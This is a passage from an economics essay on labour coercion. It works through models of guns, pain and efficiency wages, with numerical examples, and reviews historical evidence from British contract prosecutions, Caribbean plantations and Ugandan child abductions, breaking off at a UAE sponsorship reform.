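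In the example with *η* = 1, raising the outside option from 0 to 0.2 reduces guns from 0.62 to 0.60. The worker gains 0.22, slightly more than the increase in the outside option.

This result does not hold for every outside option, however. The table shows what happens over a wider range.

| Outside option | Effort | Pay after success | Pain after failure | Guns | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
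| −1 | 0.77 | 0 | 3.32 | 0.46 | −1.46 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.62 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.58 | 1.36 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The employer buys fewer guns as the worker's alternatives improve only while he uses both pay and pain, which here happens when the outside option is between about −0.43 and 0.81. Below that range he pays nothing, and he buys more guns as alternatives improve so that he can keep paying nothing. Above it he no longer uses pain, so as alternatives improve he can keep the worker only by paying more, buying more guns, or both.

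In 2014 Acemoglu and Wolitzky published a correction that limits their results to cases in which the worker's lack of money matters. If the outside option is good enough, the employer pays the worker even after a failure and can then get first-best effort. But their added condition allows outside options up to about 1.90 in this example, so it does not exclude the range in which guns increase. Their claim that better alternatives reduce coercion can therefore be relied on only for workers who face both pay and pain. In all four rows of the table, though, workers with better alternatives are better off.

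### When workers are scarce

The best-known explanation of why coercion arises is that labour is scarce. Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, begins with Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates. But peasants were leaving for newly conquered land in the east and southeast, and landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

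Domar argues that a landowner cannot live off free workers if land is plentiful. A peasant who can farm good land elsewhere will not work for less than he could earn there, which leaves nothing for the landowner. Domar writes that of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, "any two elements but never all three can exist simultaneously". In nineteenth-century Russian novels, a landowner's standing still depended on how many peasants he owned, and the novelists seldom mentioned how much land he had.

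The last row of the table above shows a similar case, in which the employer needs force because workers have good alternatives. The worker's outside option is 1.3, so the employer would lose at least 0.40 by hiring a free worker. With guns, he makes a profit of 0.05.

Domar thought that serfdom required a government willing to impose it as well as scarce labour, since the American North had plenty of land but became a region of family farms. Some landowners did not want such a government. In Russia, the great magnates favoured free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection, while the soldiers who were losing workers to them opposed it.

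Domar also explains how serfdom might end. An owner will free a worker only if the extra output exceeds the extra cost, which is a free worker's wage minus the cost of keeping a slave. Suppose a free worker produces 10 and a slave 7, while the wage is 6 and a slave's keep costs 2. Freedom would add 3 to output and 4 to costs, so the owner keeps the slave. If population growth pushes the wage down to 4, freedom adds only 2 to costs, so the owner frees the slave.

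The rival theory is that a shortage of labor frees workers. After the Black Death killed much of Western Europe's population in the fourteenth century, serfdom there did not return and in many places declined further. Historians whom Acemoglu and Wolitzky call neo-Malthusian argue that the shortage gave workers better opportunities, particularly in towns, and that lords could no longer hold them. Domar admitted that his own hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining this. He considered whether English landowners had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400.

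In 1976, the historian Robert Brenner objected that the neo-Malthusian theory doesn't explain why serfdom became harsher in Eastern Europe, where population also fell.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a scarcity of workers affects coercion in two opposing ways. Fewer workers produce less output, which raises its price, makes each success more valuable, and leads employers to use more coercion. But scarcity also raises wages outside the coercive sector. This improves workers' outside option, which reduces coercion as long as employers use both pay and pain. In that range, the employer's choice of effort and coercion depends only on the value of success minus the outside option, so scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of success by more than it raises the outside option.

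Suppose scarcity raises the value of success from 2 to 2.4 and the outside option from 0 to 0.2. The difference between them grows from 2 to 2.2, and at *η* = 1 guns rise from 0.62 to 0.64. If the value of success instead rises to 2.2 and the outside option to 0.5, the difference shrinks to 1.7 and guns fall to 0.58. The worker gains in both cases, since the better outside option outweighs the small increase in guns in the first case and comes with fewer guns in the second. Coercion can therefore increase after a fall in population without making workers worse off than before.

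Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that after the Black Death, Western European towns gave workers somewhere to go. In the east, towns were few and weak, and Western demand for Eastern crops kept prices high. This is plausible, but a model with two opposing effects can fit almost any outcome until someone measures the effects. Klein and Ogilvie used this framework in *Was Domar Right?* to study Bohemian villages in 1757 and found that labor scarcity increased coercion overall.

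Labor scarcity can also make guns a bad investment. If employers have to buy guns before they know whether they will find a worker, some will go unused. An employer with a 50% chance of finding a worker behaves as if guns cost twice as much, which would reduce his guns from 1.20 to 0.62 when *η* is 0.5. This effect fits an earlier argument by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson that European colonizers set up coercive institutions where there were many people to coerce.

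Each employer's guns also worsen the alternatives of other employers' workers, because a runaway may end up with another coercive employer and have to escape again. Suppose this happens to one runaway in five, and life outside the coercive sector is worth 0. At *η* = 1, the outside option falls to −0.16 and guns rise slightly to 0.64. The worker's payoff falls from −0.62 to −0.80, mostly because of other employers' guns.

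### Which assumptions matter

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results depend on hidden effort and the worker's lack of money. If the worker had enough money to pay any fine, each unit of guns would save the employer one unit of pay, whether or not the work succeeded. At *η* = 1 the employer would buy 1 unit of guns instead of 0.62, and this amount would not depend on the price of output or the worker's alternatives.

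They say the same is true if the employer can see effort. This is right if the contract still leaves the worker some pay, but not if the employer would like to pay less than nothing. In the example, an employer who could see effort would pay a penniless worker nothing, buy 0.65 units of guns and demand an effort of 0.75, well above the first-best level. With better monitoring, the worker would avoid the beatings but still be overworked.

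The assumption of risk neutrality matters less. If the worker dislikes risk and the payoff from money is again its square root, cutting the payoff after success by 0.5 saves the employer 0.75 if that payoff starts at 1, and 1.75 if it starts at 2. Harder work requires a higher payoff after success, so guns save the employer more when effort is high. This strengthens the link between effort and coercion, although Acemoglu and Wolitzky need a further condition to prove it when the employer neither pays nor punishes after a failure.

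The employer's ability to inflict pain is more important. In the first row of the earlier table, where he can use only pay, the worker has a rent of 0.18 and would stay without any threat. Guns would be useless in that case, because making the worker's alternatives worse does not let the employer cut pay without reducing effort. A ban on beatings could therefore remove the employer's reason for posting guards at the gate, at least for workers whose outside option is below 0.18. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect similar results from other versions of the model in which the participation constraint binds without pain.

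Costly punishment has a similar but weaker effect. Each unit of guns replaces one unit of pay after success with one unit of pain after failure, so on average it saves the employer *a* in pay and costs him (1 − *a*)*λ* in punishment, where *λ* is again the cost of inflicting a unit of pain. With *λ* = 0.5 and *η* = 1, he buys 0.34 units of guns instead of 0.62. Effort is 0.56, compared with 0.49 if he had no guns, and the total is 0.28 instead of 0.58. With *λ* = 1, he does best by buying no guns and using pay alone.

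Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that their predictions about prices, productivity and outside options still hold when punishment is costly, provided each further unit of pain costs no more to inflict than the last. This condition may fail for severe whippings, because of the lost work. The finding that guns reduce total welfare does not need the condition. Whatever punishment costs, each unit by which guns worsen the worker's alternatives saves the employer at most one unit of pay, and only when the worker succeeds.

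## The threat of dismissal

Most employers today are not allowed to beat workers or stop them from leaving, so the harshest punishment they can use is dismissal. Rasmusen traces the idea that high pay strengthens this threat to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. Dismissal is little threat, however, to a worker who can immediately get the same pay elsewhere. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) explain that the threat can still work when every employer pays the same high wage, because high wages reduce the number of jobs and a dismissed worker has to spend time unemployed.

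In the running example, an employer could dismiss the worker after every failure. The value of keeping the job would then have to provide the difference of 2.5 between success and failure.

### The no-shirking condition

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's slightly different set-up, firms can't judge a worker's effort from output, but they sometimes catch shirkers and never accuse a diligent worker by mistake. Workers are identical and risk-neutral, and either work properly or do nothing. The table gives the symbols, with time measured in years. The letter *w* now means a yearly wage, and *u* now means the unemployment rate.

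| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | Wage | To be found |
| *e* | What a year's effort costs the worker | 1 |
| *w̄* | Unemployment benefit | 0 |
| *q* | Rate at which a firm catches a shirker | 1 a year |
| *b* | Rate at which jobs end for other reasons, such as relocation | 0.1 a year |
| *a* | Rate at which an unemployed worker finds a job | Depends on *u* |
| *r* | Rate at which workers discount the future | 0.05 a year |
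| *u* | Unemployment rate | 5% or 10% |

Let *V_N* be the lifetime value of having a job and working hard, *V_S* the value of having a job and shirking, and *V_U* the value of being unemployed. Shapiro and Stiglitz treat each as an asset whose yearly return equals the income it brings plus any expected gain or loss:

*rV_N* = *w* − *e* − *b*(*V_N* − *V_U*)

*rV_S* = *w* − (*b* + *q*)(*V_S* − *V_U*)

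*rV_U* = *w̄* + *a*(*V_N* − *V_U*)

A shirker avoids the effort *e* but loses the job at rate *b* + *q* instead of *b*. The third equation uses *V_N* because, in equilibrium, people who find a job do not shirk.

The worker is indifferent between working and shirking when *V_N* equals *V_S*. Subtracting the second equation from the first then shows that working hard is worthwhile if:

*q*(*V_N* − *V_U*) ≥ *e*

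The left side is the yearly risk of getting caught multiplied by what the worker would lose, and the right side is the effort saved by shirking. The difference *V_N* − *V_U* is the worker's rent. In the example it must be at least 1. If firms caught shirkers only once every two years, it would have to be at least 2.

To find the wage that produces this rent, subtract the third equation from the first:

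(*r* + *a* + *b*)(*V_N* − *V_U*) = *w* − *e* − *w̄*

Combining the last two lines gives *w* ≥ *e* + *w̄* + (*e*/*q*)(*r* + *a* + *b*). When unemployment is steady, the number of people losing jobs equals the number finding them, so *b*(1 − *u*) = *au*, and *a* + *b* is equal to *b*/*u*. The no-shirking condition is therefore:

*w* ≥ *e* + *w̄* + (*e*/*q*)(*r* + *b*/*u*)

In the example, 5% unemployment gives 1 + 0 + (0.05 + 0.1/0.05) = 3.05, and 10% unemployment gives 1 + 0 + (0.05 + 0.1/0.1) = 2.05.

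| Unemployment rate | Average time out of work | Wage needed to prevent shirking |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 months | 6.05 |
| 5% | 6.3 months | 3.05 |
| 10% | 13.3 months | 2.05 |
| 20% | 30 months | 1.55 |

The rent is 1 in every row. At low unemployment, the firm has to pay a much higher wage to create that rent because a dismissed worker would soon earn the same high wage elsewhere. As unemployment approaches zero, the necessary wage grows without limit, so full employment and hard work cannot coexist in this model. Acemoglu (2024) derives the same condition in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of MIT lecture slides, and describes this as the sense in which unemployment disciplines workers.

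The unemployment rate depends on how much workers produce. Suppose one more worker would add 2.05 a year to output when 90% of people have jobs, and 1.55 when everyone does. The wage then settles at 2.05, with 10% unemployed. An unemployed person would rather work hard for 2 than wait for a job at 2.05. Working for 2 leaves 1 a year after subtracting effort, while waiting is worth only 0.9 a year, the rate of finding a job multiplied by the rent of 1. But they would do no work if a firm hired them at 2, and they cannot credibly promise otherwise.

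Rasmusen notes that employers in this position behave oddly, paying more than is needed to attract workers and turning away outsiders who offer to work for less. They may also reject a talented applicant, because someone who could easily find another job has little to fear from losing this one.

### Why dismissal needs a rent and pain does not

Because dismissal only returns workers to their outside option, an employer with no other threat first has to give them something worth losing.

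Suppose every firm dismisses anyone it catches shirking and also inflicts pain worth *z*. The no-shirking condition becomes *q*(*V_N* − *V_U* + *z*) ≥ *e*, so each unit of pain replaces one unit of rent. At 10% unemployment, a threat of 0.5 cuts the necessary wage from 2.05 to about 1.53, and a threat of 1 cuts it to 1, which only compensates the worker for the effort. Unemployment is then no longer needed to deter shirking, because even a worker who could get an identical job immediately would want to avoid the pain.

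The firms in this model never punish the innocent, so such a threat would deter all shirking without hurting anyone. Whether workers would gain from it depends on the demand for labour. In the example, everyone would have a job, and employers competing for workers would pay 1.55. The average worker's payoff, counting the unemployed and subtracting effort, would fall from about 0.95 to 0.55. But if an extra worker always added 2.05 to output, the wage would stay at 2.05 and the average payoff would rise to 1.05, because the unemployed would find work. Both calculations assume honest employers who can tell laziness from bad luck. In Chwe's model, employers cannot tell the difference, and the people they hurt have worked hard.

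In the earlier model with pay alone, a worse outside option would not make a worker who earned a rent work harder. An employer who relies on dismissal does gain from a worse outside option, because it makes the same job more painful to lose. Raising the unemployment benefit from 0 to 0.5 raises the necessary wage by 0.5 at any given unemployment rate. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that firms will therefore offer the smallest benefit the law allows, even if workers badly want insurance against losing their jobs. A blacklist that kept dismissed workers out of other firms would let employers pay less.

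Dismissal can be a threat even when the worker would find another job. A farm labourer with a permanent place may fear falling back to casual work at a lower wage. Shapiro and Stiglitz also mention moving expenses, time spent searching, and skills that are useful in only one job. The workers in their model are identical, so dismissal carries no stigma. If it did, a bad reference that reduced a worker's future earnings by 1 would deter shirking as much as pain equivalent to losing 1. Shapiro and Stiglitz expect the threat of unemployment to matter most in low-paid, low-skilled manual work, where employers give less weight to employment history.

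Krulce (1992), in *Efficiency Wages and Executive Compensation*, doubts that employers often need to leave workers a rent. He proved that, in principal-agent contracts where pay can depend on results, the agent gets exactly the outside option if working harder does not make the agent more averse to risk. The same result held in more than 96% of simulations without that assumption. Krulce concludes that the shirking model of high wages may have weak foundations.

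This objection applies better to executives' pay than to a labourer's, because executives usually have something to lose. In the running example, a worker with 1.25 to lose earns no rent, because the employer can impose a fine, while a penniless worker earns a rent of 1.25. Krulce himself adds that the model leaves out the costs of gathering information and designing contracts, and that rents may be more common once these are included.

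### When workers are expensive to replace

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that a firm "can get all the labor it wants" at the going wage. It replaces a dismissed worker immediately and at no cost with someone equally good from the first day. The only other penalty they consider is a pay cut, which would make the worker shirk again, so every firm prefers to dismiss.

Suppose instead that hiring and training a replacement costs 3. A diligent worker produces 3 a year and earns 2.05, which leaves the firm 0.95. That makes a diligent worker worth 0.95/0.15, or about 6.33, to the firm after allowing for discounting and the chance that the job ends. If a shirker would never work again, the firm gains 3.33 by replacing them. But if the shirker would work hard after a warning, the firm gets 6.33 by forgiving them and only 3.33 by replacing them.

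Workers who expect a warning have no reason to work hard until they get one. Rasmusen asks how a principal can avoid being too merciful "when mercy is not only kind but profitable". If firms forgive half the shirkers they catch, they in effect halve *q*. At 10% unemployment, the wage they must pay then rises from 2.05 to 3.1, which is more than the worker produces.

The size of the firm also matters. If a hundred employees are watching, an employer may be willing to spend 3 to replace one shirker so that the others keep believing the threat. An employer with a single worker has no other employees to convince, and the next recruit may never hear about the dismissal. Xu Lee's parent faces a similar choice, and accepts a loss by punishing now so that later threats will be believed. If replacing a worker cost more than 6.33, the firm would not hire anyone new, but it would still dismiss a hopeless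 shirker to save the wage.

Replacement costs matter more when the employer judges by results. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, firms never have to dismiss anyone for shirking, because the threat is enough to prevent it. But in the running example, an employer who dismissed the worker after every failure would lose a diligent worker one time in ten. At a replacement cost of 3, this would add 0.3 to the average cost of each attempt, even if everyone worked hard.

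*Institutions and Contract Enforcement* (2008) tested the effect of barriers to dismissal in an experimental labour market with repeated dealings between firms and workers. The barriers greatly reduced workers' performance because firms could no longer use the threat of dismissal effectively. Firms also relied more on one-off hiring, and more relationships were either very short or very long. Although the barriers were rules rather than training costs, the experiment tested the same prediction, that workers slack when they know their employer is unlikely to dismiss them.

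Training can also strengthen the threat of dismissal. Workers who earn more because they have learned skills that only one firm values lose that extra pay when they leave. The employer also loses when the job ends, so the threat depends on whether the employer can bear that loss.

### The wage premium as power

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis built a similar model and drew a political conclusion from it. No court can enforce a promise to work hard, so an employer offers a job better than the worker's alternatives and renews it only if satisfied with the work. Bowles and Gintis call the extra pay an enforcement rent. They see it as a source of power, because the employer can change what the worker does by threatening to take it away.

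The threat of dismissal gives an employer power over a worker who would lose by leaving. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's example, a dismissed worker loses 1, while an employer whose worker quits loses nothing because someone else is waiting for the job. Bowles stresses in a later textbook that employers have this power even under perfect competition, without being large or colluding with others. This contradicts a common view of the labour market. Krulce reports that Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer does not really have authority over an employee, since a contract that both have agreed to governs them equally. Their argument is convincing if either side can walk away without loss, but the worker in Shapiro and Stiglitz's example cannot.

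The threat of dismissal is an unusual source of power because the worker subject to it is better off than someone the employer has no hold over. A worker who earned only the outside option could ignore the threat but would be poorer. Pain and guns, by contrast, give the employer power by making the worker's prospects worse. Bowles and Gintis's claim is about who can make whom do what, so it can apply even to a well-paid worker. An employer could use the same threat to demand things unrelated to output, such as silence about a dangerous machine. Each unpleasant demand makes the job less valuable and so weakens the threat, which limits how much the employer can demand.

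The imbalance also depends on the employer being able to replace workers at no cost. If a worker who quits loses 1 but costs the employer 3 to replace, the worker can use the threat of leaving to bargain for better pay or conditions.

### Employers who could use violence

In 2020 the economist Suresh Naidu compared slaveholders, who could use violence, with employers, who can only dismiss their workers. He argued that one more free worker costs an employer more than the same work would cost a slaveholder.

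At 10% unemployment, the employer in the example pays 2.05 for a year's work, of which 1 compensates the worker for the effort and 1.05 makes dismissal hurt. A slaveholder who can threaten pain worth 1 needs to pay neither. If another worker would add only 1.5 to output, the employer will not hire one, but a slaveholder will put another slave to work as long as feeding, guarding and punishing that slave costs less than 1.5.

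The difference is greater for the economy as a whole. Raising employment from 90% to 95% increases the necessary wage from 2.05 to 3.05 for everyone, including those already employed. Slaveholders face no such increase, because they don't need a pool of idle slaves to frighten the others into working.

A planter who had to buy slaves would not have kept all of this saving. Competition among buyers raised the price of a slave to reflect the wages the owner would avoid paying, so much of the gain went to the captor or the seller. An owner who used a slave himself also gave up the income from hiring the slave out. Naidu's argument therefore better explains why slaveholders as a group profited from violence than why any particular planter would have had lower costs than a farmer with hired hands.

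It also applies less to some kinds of work. Rasmusen points out that slaveowners in the American South sometimes paid wages to slaves, although no law required it, and did so more for careful work such as carpentry than for picking cotton. The law let owners whip slaves, but in those jobs they still found it worthwhile to offer something the slave could lose.

### Do better-paid workers work harder?

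The theory predicts that people will shirk less when their pay is high compared with their alternatives. This is hard to test because firms choose what to pay. A firm with higher wages and better workers may simply have recruited more carefully.

Peter Cappelli and Keith Chauvin partly avoided this problem in 1991 by studying a company that had a uniform pay policy across many plants. Since local wages differed, the same pay was generous in some places and ordinary in others. Plants where the company paid more relative to local employers had fewer disciplinary dismissals, as the theory predicts. But generous pay also attracts better applicants, so workers at these plants may have been more conscientious, not just more afraid of dismissal. Dismissals are also an imperfect measure of shirking because they depend on how strict the managers are.

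In *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, Krueger (1991) tested whether employers pay more when they supervise less, using fast-food chains that have both franchised and company-owned restaurants. Franchise owners keep the profits, so they have more reason to watch their staff closely than the salaried managers of company-owned restaurants do. Krueger found that company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers 9% more and full-time crew 2% more. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but a 2% premium adds little to what crew would lose if they were dismissed.

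Freedman and Kosová (2010) found in *Agency and Compensation* that starting wages were roughly the same in both kinds of restaurant, but pay rose faster with experience in the company-owned ones. This suggests another explanation, that the companies were deferring pay rather than adding to it. A worker on deferred pay has something to lose but may earn no more over a whole career than someone in a closely supervised job. The difference matters because only a premium over the whole career gives workers a rent and causes unemployment.

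Freedman and Kosová examined the same question in American hotels between 2003 and 2009. They compared hotels in the same chain and followed hotels that switched between franchised and company management, which rules out many fixed differences between hotels. Company-managed hotels, where supervision was looser, were more likely to advertise starting pay above the legal minimum, and they paid existing staff more relative to new recruits. They were also more likely to start workers on a lower probationary wage. Franchised hotels more often gave bonuses and merit raises, perhaps because their owners knew who had worked well. Freedman and Kosová conclude that supervision affects the timing of pay, but they cannot tell whether it affects the lifetime total.

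They also quote a former hotel housekeeper who skipped the vacuuming and wiped sinks dry instead of cleaning them, because the inspector could not tell the difference. The housekeeper wrote that better pay might have led to cleaner toilets. Fear of dismissal can't be the reason, since nobody would have noticed either way. The housekeeper seems to be describing a fair exchange of good work for good pay, which is the main rival explanation for many of these findings.

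*The Payoffs of Higher Pay* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) has better data on what workers did. A large American company introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour for all its staff. About half of its more than forty warehouses already paid that much, while the others had to raise pay by $0.50 to $2. Head office set the minimum for the whole company, so it did not choose particular warehouses for raises. Emanuel and Harrington compared how the two groups of warehouses changed afterwards.

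A raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved the rate at which workers left, reduced absences by 18.6% and increased the number of boxes moved per hour by 5.7%. These gains fully covered the cost of the raise. The raise came during the pandemic, but an earlier raise of $2 at one warehouse had similar effects.

Emanuel and Harrington write that these results could come from fear of losing a better job, a wish to repay the employer's generosity, the skills that workers gain by staying longer, or better recruits. They can partly rule out better recruits, because about half of the fall in absences remains when they follow the same individuals over time. They also find that workers at a staffing agency got better ratings in their better-paid assignments than in their worse-paid ones.

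This still does not distinguish fear of dismissal from goodwill. The company did not systematically track how many boxes each person moved, so it would have had trouble identifying slow workers to dismiss, but it could easily see who was absent. The threat of dismissal therefore explains the fall in absences more convincingly than the rise in boxes moved.

The same doubts apply to Henry Ford's experience. Ford introduced a company minimum wage in 1914 and later called it "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made". Raff and Summers concluded in 1987 that it raised productivity by reducing turnover and absences. Some of that gain could have come from training fewer new workers.

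Legal minimum wages are a weaker test because they raise pay at other firms too, so a dismissed worker loses less than after a raise at one firm alone. Emanuel and Harrington report that Ku found tomato pickers in Florida became more productive after an increase, while Hill found the opposite for strawberry pickers in California. Jayaraman and colleagues studied tea pickers in India whom employers could not easily dismiss, and found that productivity rose sharply after a minimum wage increase but the effect soon faded. Higher pay can evidently make people work harder for a while even when they face no serious threat of dismissal.

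*The Worker Discipline Effect* reviews studies that compare productivity with the risk and cost of losing a job. The effect of unemployment on productivity varies a good deal between countries and is strongest where relations between employers and workers are most hostile, as in the United States. Within American manufacturing, it is weaker in industries with strong unions and long-term jobs. This fits the theory, because unions can make dismissal harder. But firms also tend to lay off their least productive workers in a recession, which would raise average productivity even if the remaining workers worked no harder.

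## Historical evidence on outside options and replacement cost

The models predict that employers will punish workers less when the workers have better alternatives. If harsh treatment can injure or kill workers, the models also predict that employers will treat them worse when replacements are cheap. Both predictions are hard to test because threats that work leave little evidence. Researchers have had to rely on what clerks and survivors recorded, such as prosecutions, jailings, time in captivity, wages and deaths.

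Workers' outside options also seldom improve without other changes. When the price of coal rises, other mines offer a miner better pay, but his work also becomes more valuable to his current employer. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, better pay elsewhere usually reduces coercion and a higher output price increases it, so a study of a boom measures their combined effect.

### Workers who broke their contracts

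Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison. The Master and Servant Act of 1823 allowed magistrates to sentence him to three months of hard labour. A reform in 1867 replaced immediate imprisonment with fines, but a worker who could not pay or refused to go back to his employer could still be jailed.

*Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2011) reports more than 10,000 prosecutions of workers for breach of contract each year between 1858 and 1875, more than for petty theft. In a typical case, the magistrate threatened the worker with prison and the worker agreed to go back. Most of the cases in an 1874 parliamentary report were about leaving before the contract ended, not bad work. Many workers in these industries were on piece rates, which already gave them a reason to work hard. The law therefore resembled the guns in Acemoglu and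 Wolitzky's model, which make leaving worse, more than the whip in Chwe's, which punishes poor work.

In Naidu and Yuchtman's model, better alternatives for workers lead to more prosecutions. Suppose a worker has signed on for a wage of 100, and a replacement would cost the employer whatever wage is paid elsewhere. A prosecution costs the employer 3 and succeeds three times in four. If it succeeds, the worker has to return at the old wage and suffers a punishment equivalent to losing 4. The employer gains from prosecuting only if a replacement would cost more than 104, since a three-in-four chance of saving 4 is worth 3. A risk-neutral worker who expects a prosecution will leave only if the wage elsewhere is above 112. If the wage elsewhere is 102, the worker leaves and the employer lets him go. At 108, the threat of prosecution keeps him from leaving. At 115, he leaves and the employer prosecutes.

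To test this, Naidu and Yuchtman used records from 219 districts in England and Wales. They compared districts in coal, iron and textile counties with other districts as the prices of those goods changed. The average district had 48 prosecutions a year. A 25% price increase raised that number by almost 7 in coal districts, 16 in iron districts and about 10 in districts in the county with the most textile workers. Prosecutions for vagrancy, which the police brought, did not rise with these prices, which suggests that the increase came from employers and workers, not from stricter courts. The result held when Naidu and Yuchtman left out the boom of 1872 to 1875, when trade unions were growing quickly.

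These numbers overstate how secure the finding is. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original results and then varied the method. The results held in half of the checks, and were sensitive to comparing these prosecutions with other kinds of prosecution and to allowing each region to have its own good and bad years. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of coercion, since in the example the law has its full effect at a wage of 108, when nobody goes to court.

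Studies of other places have also found more coercion during booms. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015) cite work by Bobonis and Morrow on Puerto Rico between 1849 and 1874, when the law forced unskilled workers to work for landowners. Landowners used more coercion when coffee prices rose. In *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion of Labor*, a study of Egypt, Saleh writes that there is ample evidence that trade booms can increase coercion. This supports Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction about prices but does not confirm their prediction about outside options, because a boom usually improves those too, and coercion still rose overall.

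Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages then rose faster in counties that had prosecuted more workers. In Naidu and Yuchtman's simpler comparisons, wages rose an extra 1% to 1.5% in a county with prosecutions one standard deviation above average. The estimate falls to between 0.2% and 0.5% in most versions that control for the previous year's wages.

If the law had worked like guns, wages should have risen when it ended. Naidu and Yuchtman suggest a different explanation, that workers had accepted lower wages in return for steadier ones, and that employers could offer steady wages only because the law stopped workers from leaving in good years. When coal owners replaced yearly contracts with monthly ones in 1844, the miners asked for six months. If Naidu and Yuchtman are right, ending the penalties could have raised average wages and still made some workers worse off. The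 trade unions campaigned hard for repeal, which is some evidence that workers disliked the law, but employers had also used it against strikers. We can't tell from the wage figures alone which explanation is right.

### Planters who closed off other work

The sugar colonies of the British Caribbean are a better test of whether employers deliberately worsen workers' alternatives. When slavery ended there in 1838, many freed people wanted to farm for themselves, and how easily they could depended on the terrain. VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, a summary by the same three economists, compares two neighbouring islands. In Barbados, plantations owned over 95% of the land. In St Vincent, 70% was public land, much of it fertile hills unsuitable for sugar.

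Planters used the law to keep people on the estates. If a worker left mid-season, the planter could evict him from his cottage and destroy his crops. Colonial governments kept public land off the market or sold it only in large lots, and they often taxed small farms more heavily than estates. Magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, jailed people for setting foot on abandoned land. Wages rose sharply at emancipation but were back to their earlier level by 1848.

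Dippel and colleagues collected data on wages, imprisonment and exports for 14 colonies from 1838 to 1913. They used sugar's share of exports to measure the planters' power. The price of sugar fell by three-quarters over the period. Sugar production survived where the land suited it and collapsed in many other places, sometimes after hurricanes, so the researchers could compare colonies that had started out alike.

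Where sugar disappeared completely, they estimate that the planters' loss of power cut jailings by about 54% and raised wages by about 55%. The fall in the sugar price reduced wages by about a fifth everywhere, so the net wage gain in these colonies was about 22%. In the Virgin Islands, where hurricanes destroyed the plantations, wages nearly tripled relative to those in Barbados within 20 years.

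Wages rose as plantations lost power, but the size of the effect is less clear. In the later analysis that VoxEU summarizes, halving the plantations' economic power raised wages by 60%. Comparing two colonies, UCLA Anderson Review reports that wages rose 38% more over 76 years in Grenada, where plantation crops fell to about a quarter of exports, than in Barbados.

The later analysis attributes about three-quarters of the wage effect to reduced coercion. This estimate depends on how well jailings measure coercion, and the records don't include the reasons people were jailed. Two-thirds of court cases in Grenada between 1850 and 1890 involved planters' legal restrictions on workers, which suggests that many jailings were related to coercion. But jailings leave out evictions, taxes and the refusal to sell land. When an estate closed, its land also became available to small farmers, which would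 have raised wages even if policing hadn't changed.

These results fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model because planters worsened workers' alternatives, and did so less as sugar lost value. They also fit Domar's argument that landowners cannot live off free workers who have free land. The data on wages and jailings do not show whether overseers punished workers less for poor work, so the study does not test Chwe's model.

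### Captives who could not get away

The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began fighting the Ugandan government in 1988, abducted tens of thousands of young people. For *The Logic of Child Soldiering and Coercion* (2013), Beber and Blattman interviewed 688 survivors. Small bands raided rural homes at night and took young people of different ages almost at random. Differences between younger and older captives are therefore more likely to reflect what happened after the abduction than whom the rebels chose.

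| What survivors reported | Average | Change for each extra year of age at abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Time in captivity | 9.4 months | 0.7 months less |
| Left by a planned escape | 55% | 1 percentage point more |
| Knew where they were when they escaped | 47% | 1.3 points more |
| Forced to harm family members | 12% | 0.9 points less |
| Felt allegiance to the group | 31% | 0.9 points less |
| Received threats but no propaganda | 50% | 1.5 points less |
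| Ever received a reward | 5% | No clear change |

Children abducted at 11 stayed with the rebels about seven months longer on average than people abducted at 21. The younger captives seem to have had worse outside options because they found it harder to escape. The rebels also appear to have relied more on threats with them, although this evidence is statistically weak and covers only male captives.

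The figures on rewards fit the theory less well. In Beber and Blattman's model, a leader should reward the captives who are most able to leave. But rewards were rare, and older captives were no more likely to get them than younger ones. The rebels may have had little to give, or even the adults may have had too small a chance of escape to make rewarding them worthwhile.

The rebels may have meant some of the violence to worsen the captives' alternatives. A boy they had forced to attack his relatives would have had more reason to fear going home. Forcing such an attack is closer to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's idea of coercion than to punishment for fighting badly. It could also have been a form of indoctrination, which Beber and Blattman consider especially important in explaining why the rebels kept children.

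Comparing ages within a single group helps because replacement cost probably varied little with age, since the same raids supplied captives of all ages. A serious weakness is that the survey lacks answers from abductees who had died or never returned, about 29% of the males and 12% of the females. If adults who stayed for a long time were especially likely to die, the survivors' answers would make it falsely appear that adults generally left sooner.

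Beber and Blattman also compared rebel groups across Africa. Every group in their sample that recruited by force used child soldiers, and these groups had on average two to three times as many as the others. They found that forced recruitment of children was most common where punishing recruits cost the leaders little, as models with costly punishment predict. Blattman prefaced an early version of this comparison with the caveat "If you hold your nose and believe the data" (*The economics of child soldiering*, 2010).

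### Migrant workers who could change employer

A reform in the United Arab Emirates changed workers' alternatives more directly, by relaxing a rule on changing employers. Under the country's sponsorship system before the reform, a migrant whose contract had ended could move to another firm only with the old employer's written consent. Otherwise the worker had to renew the contract or go home.

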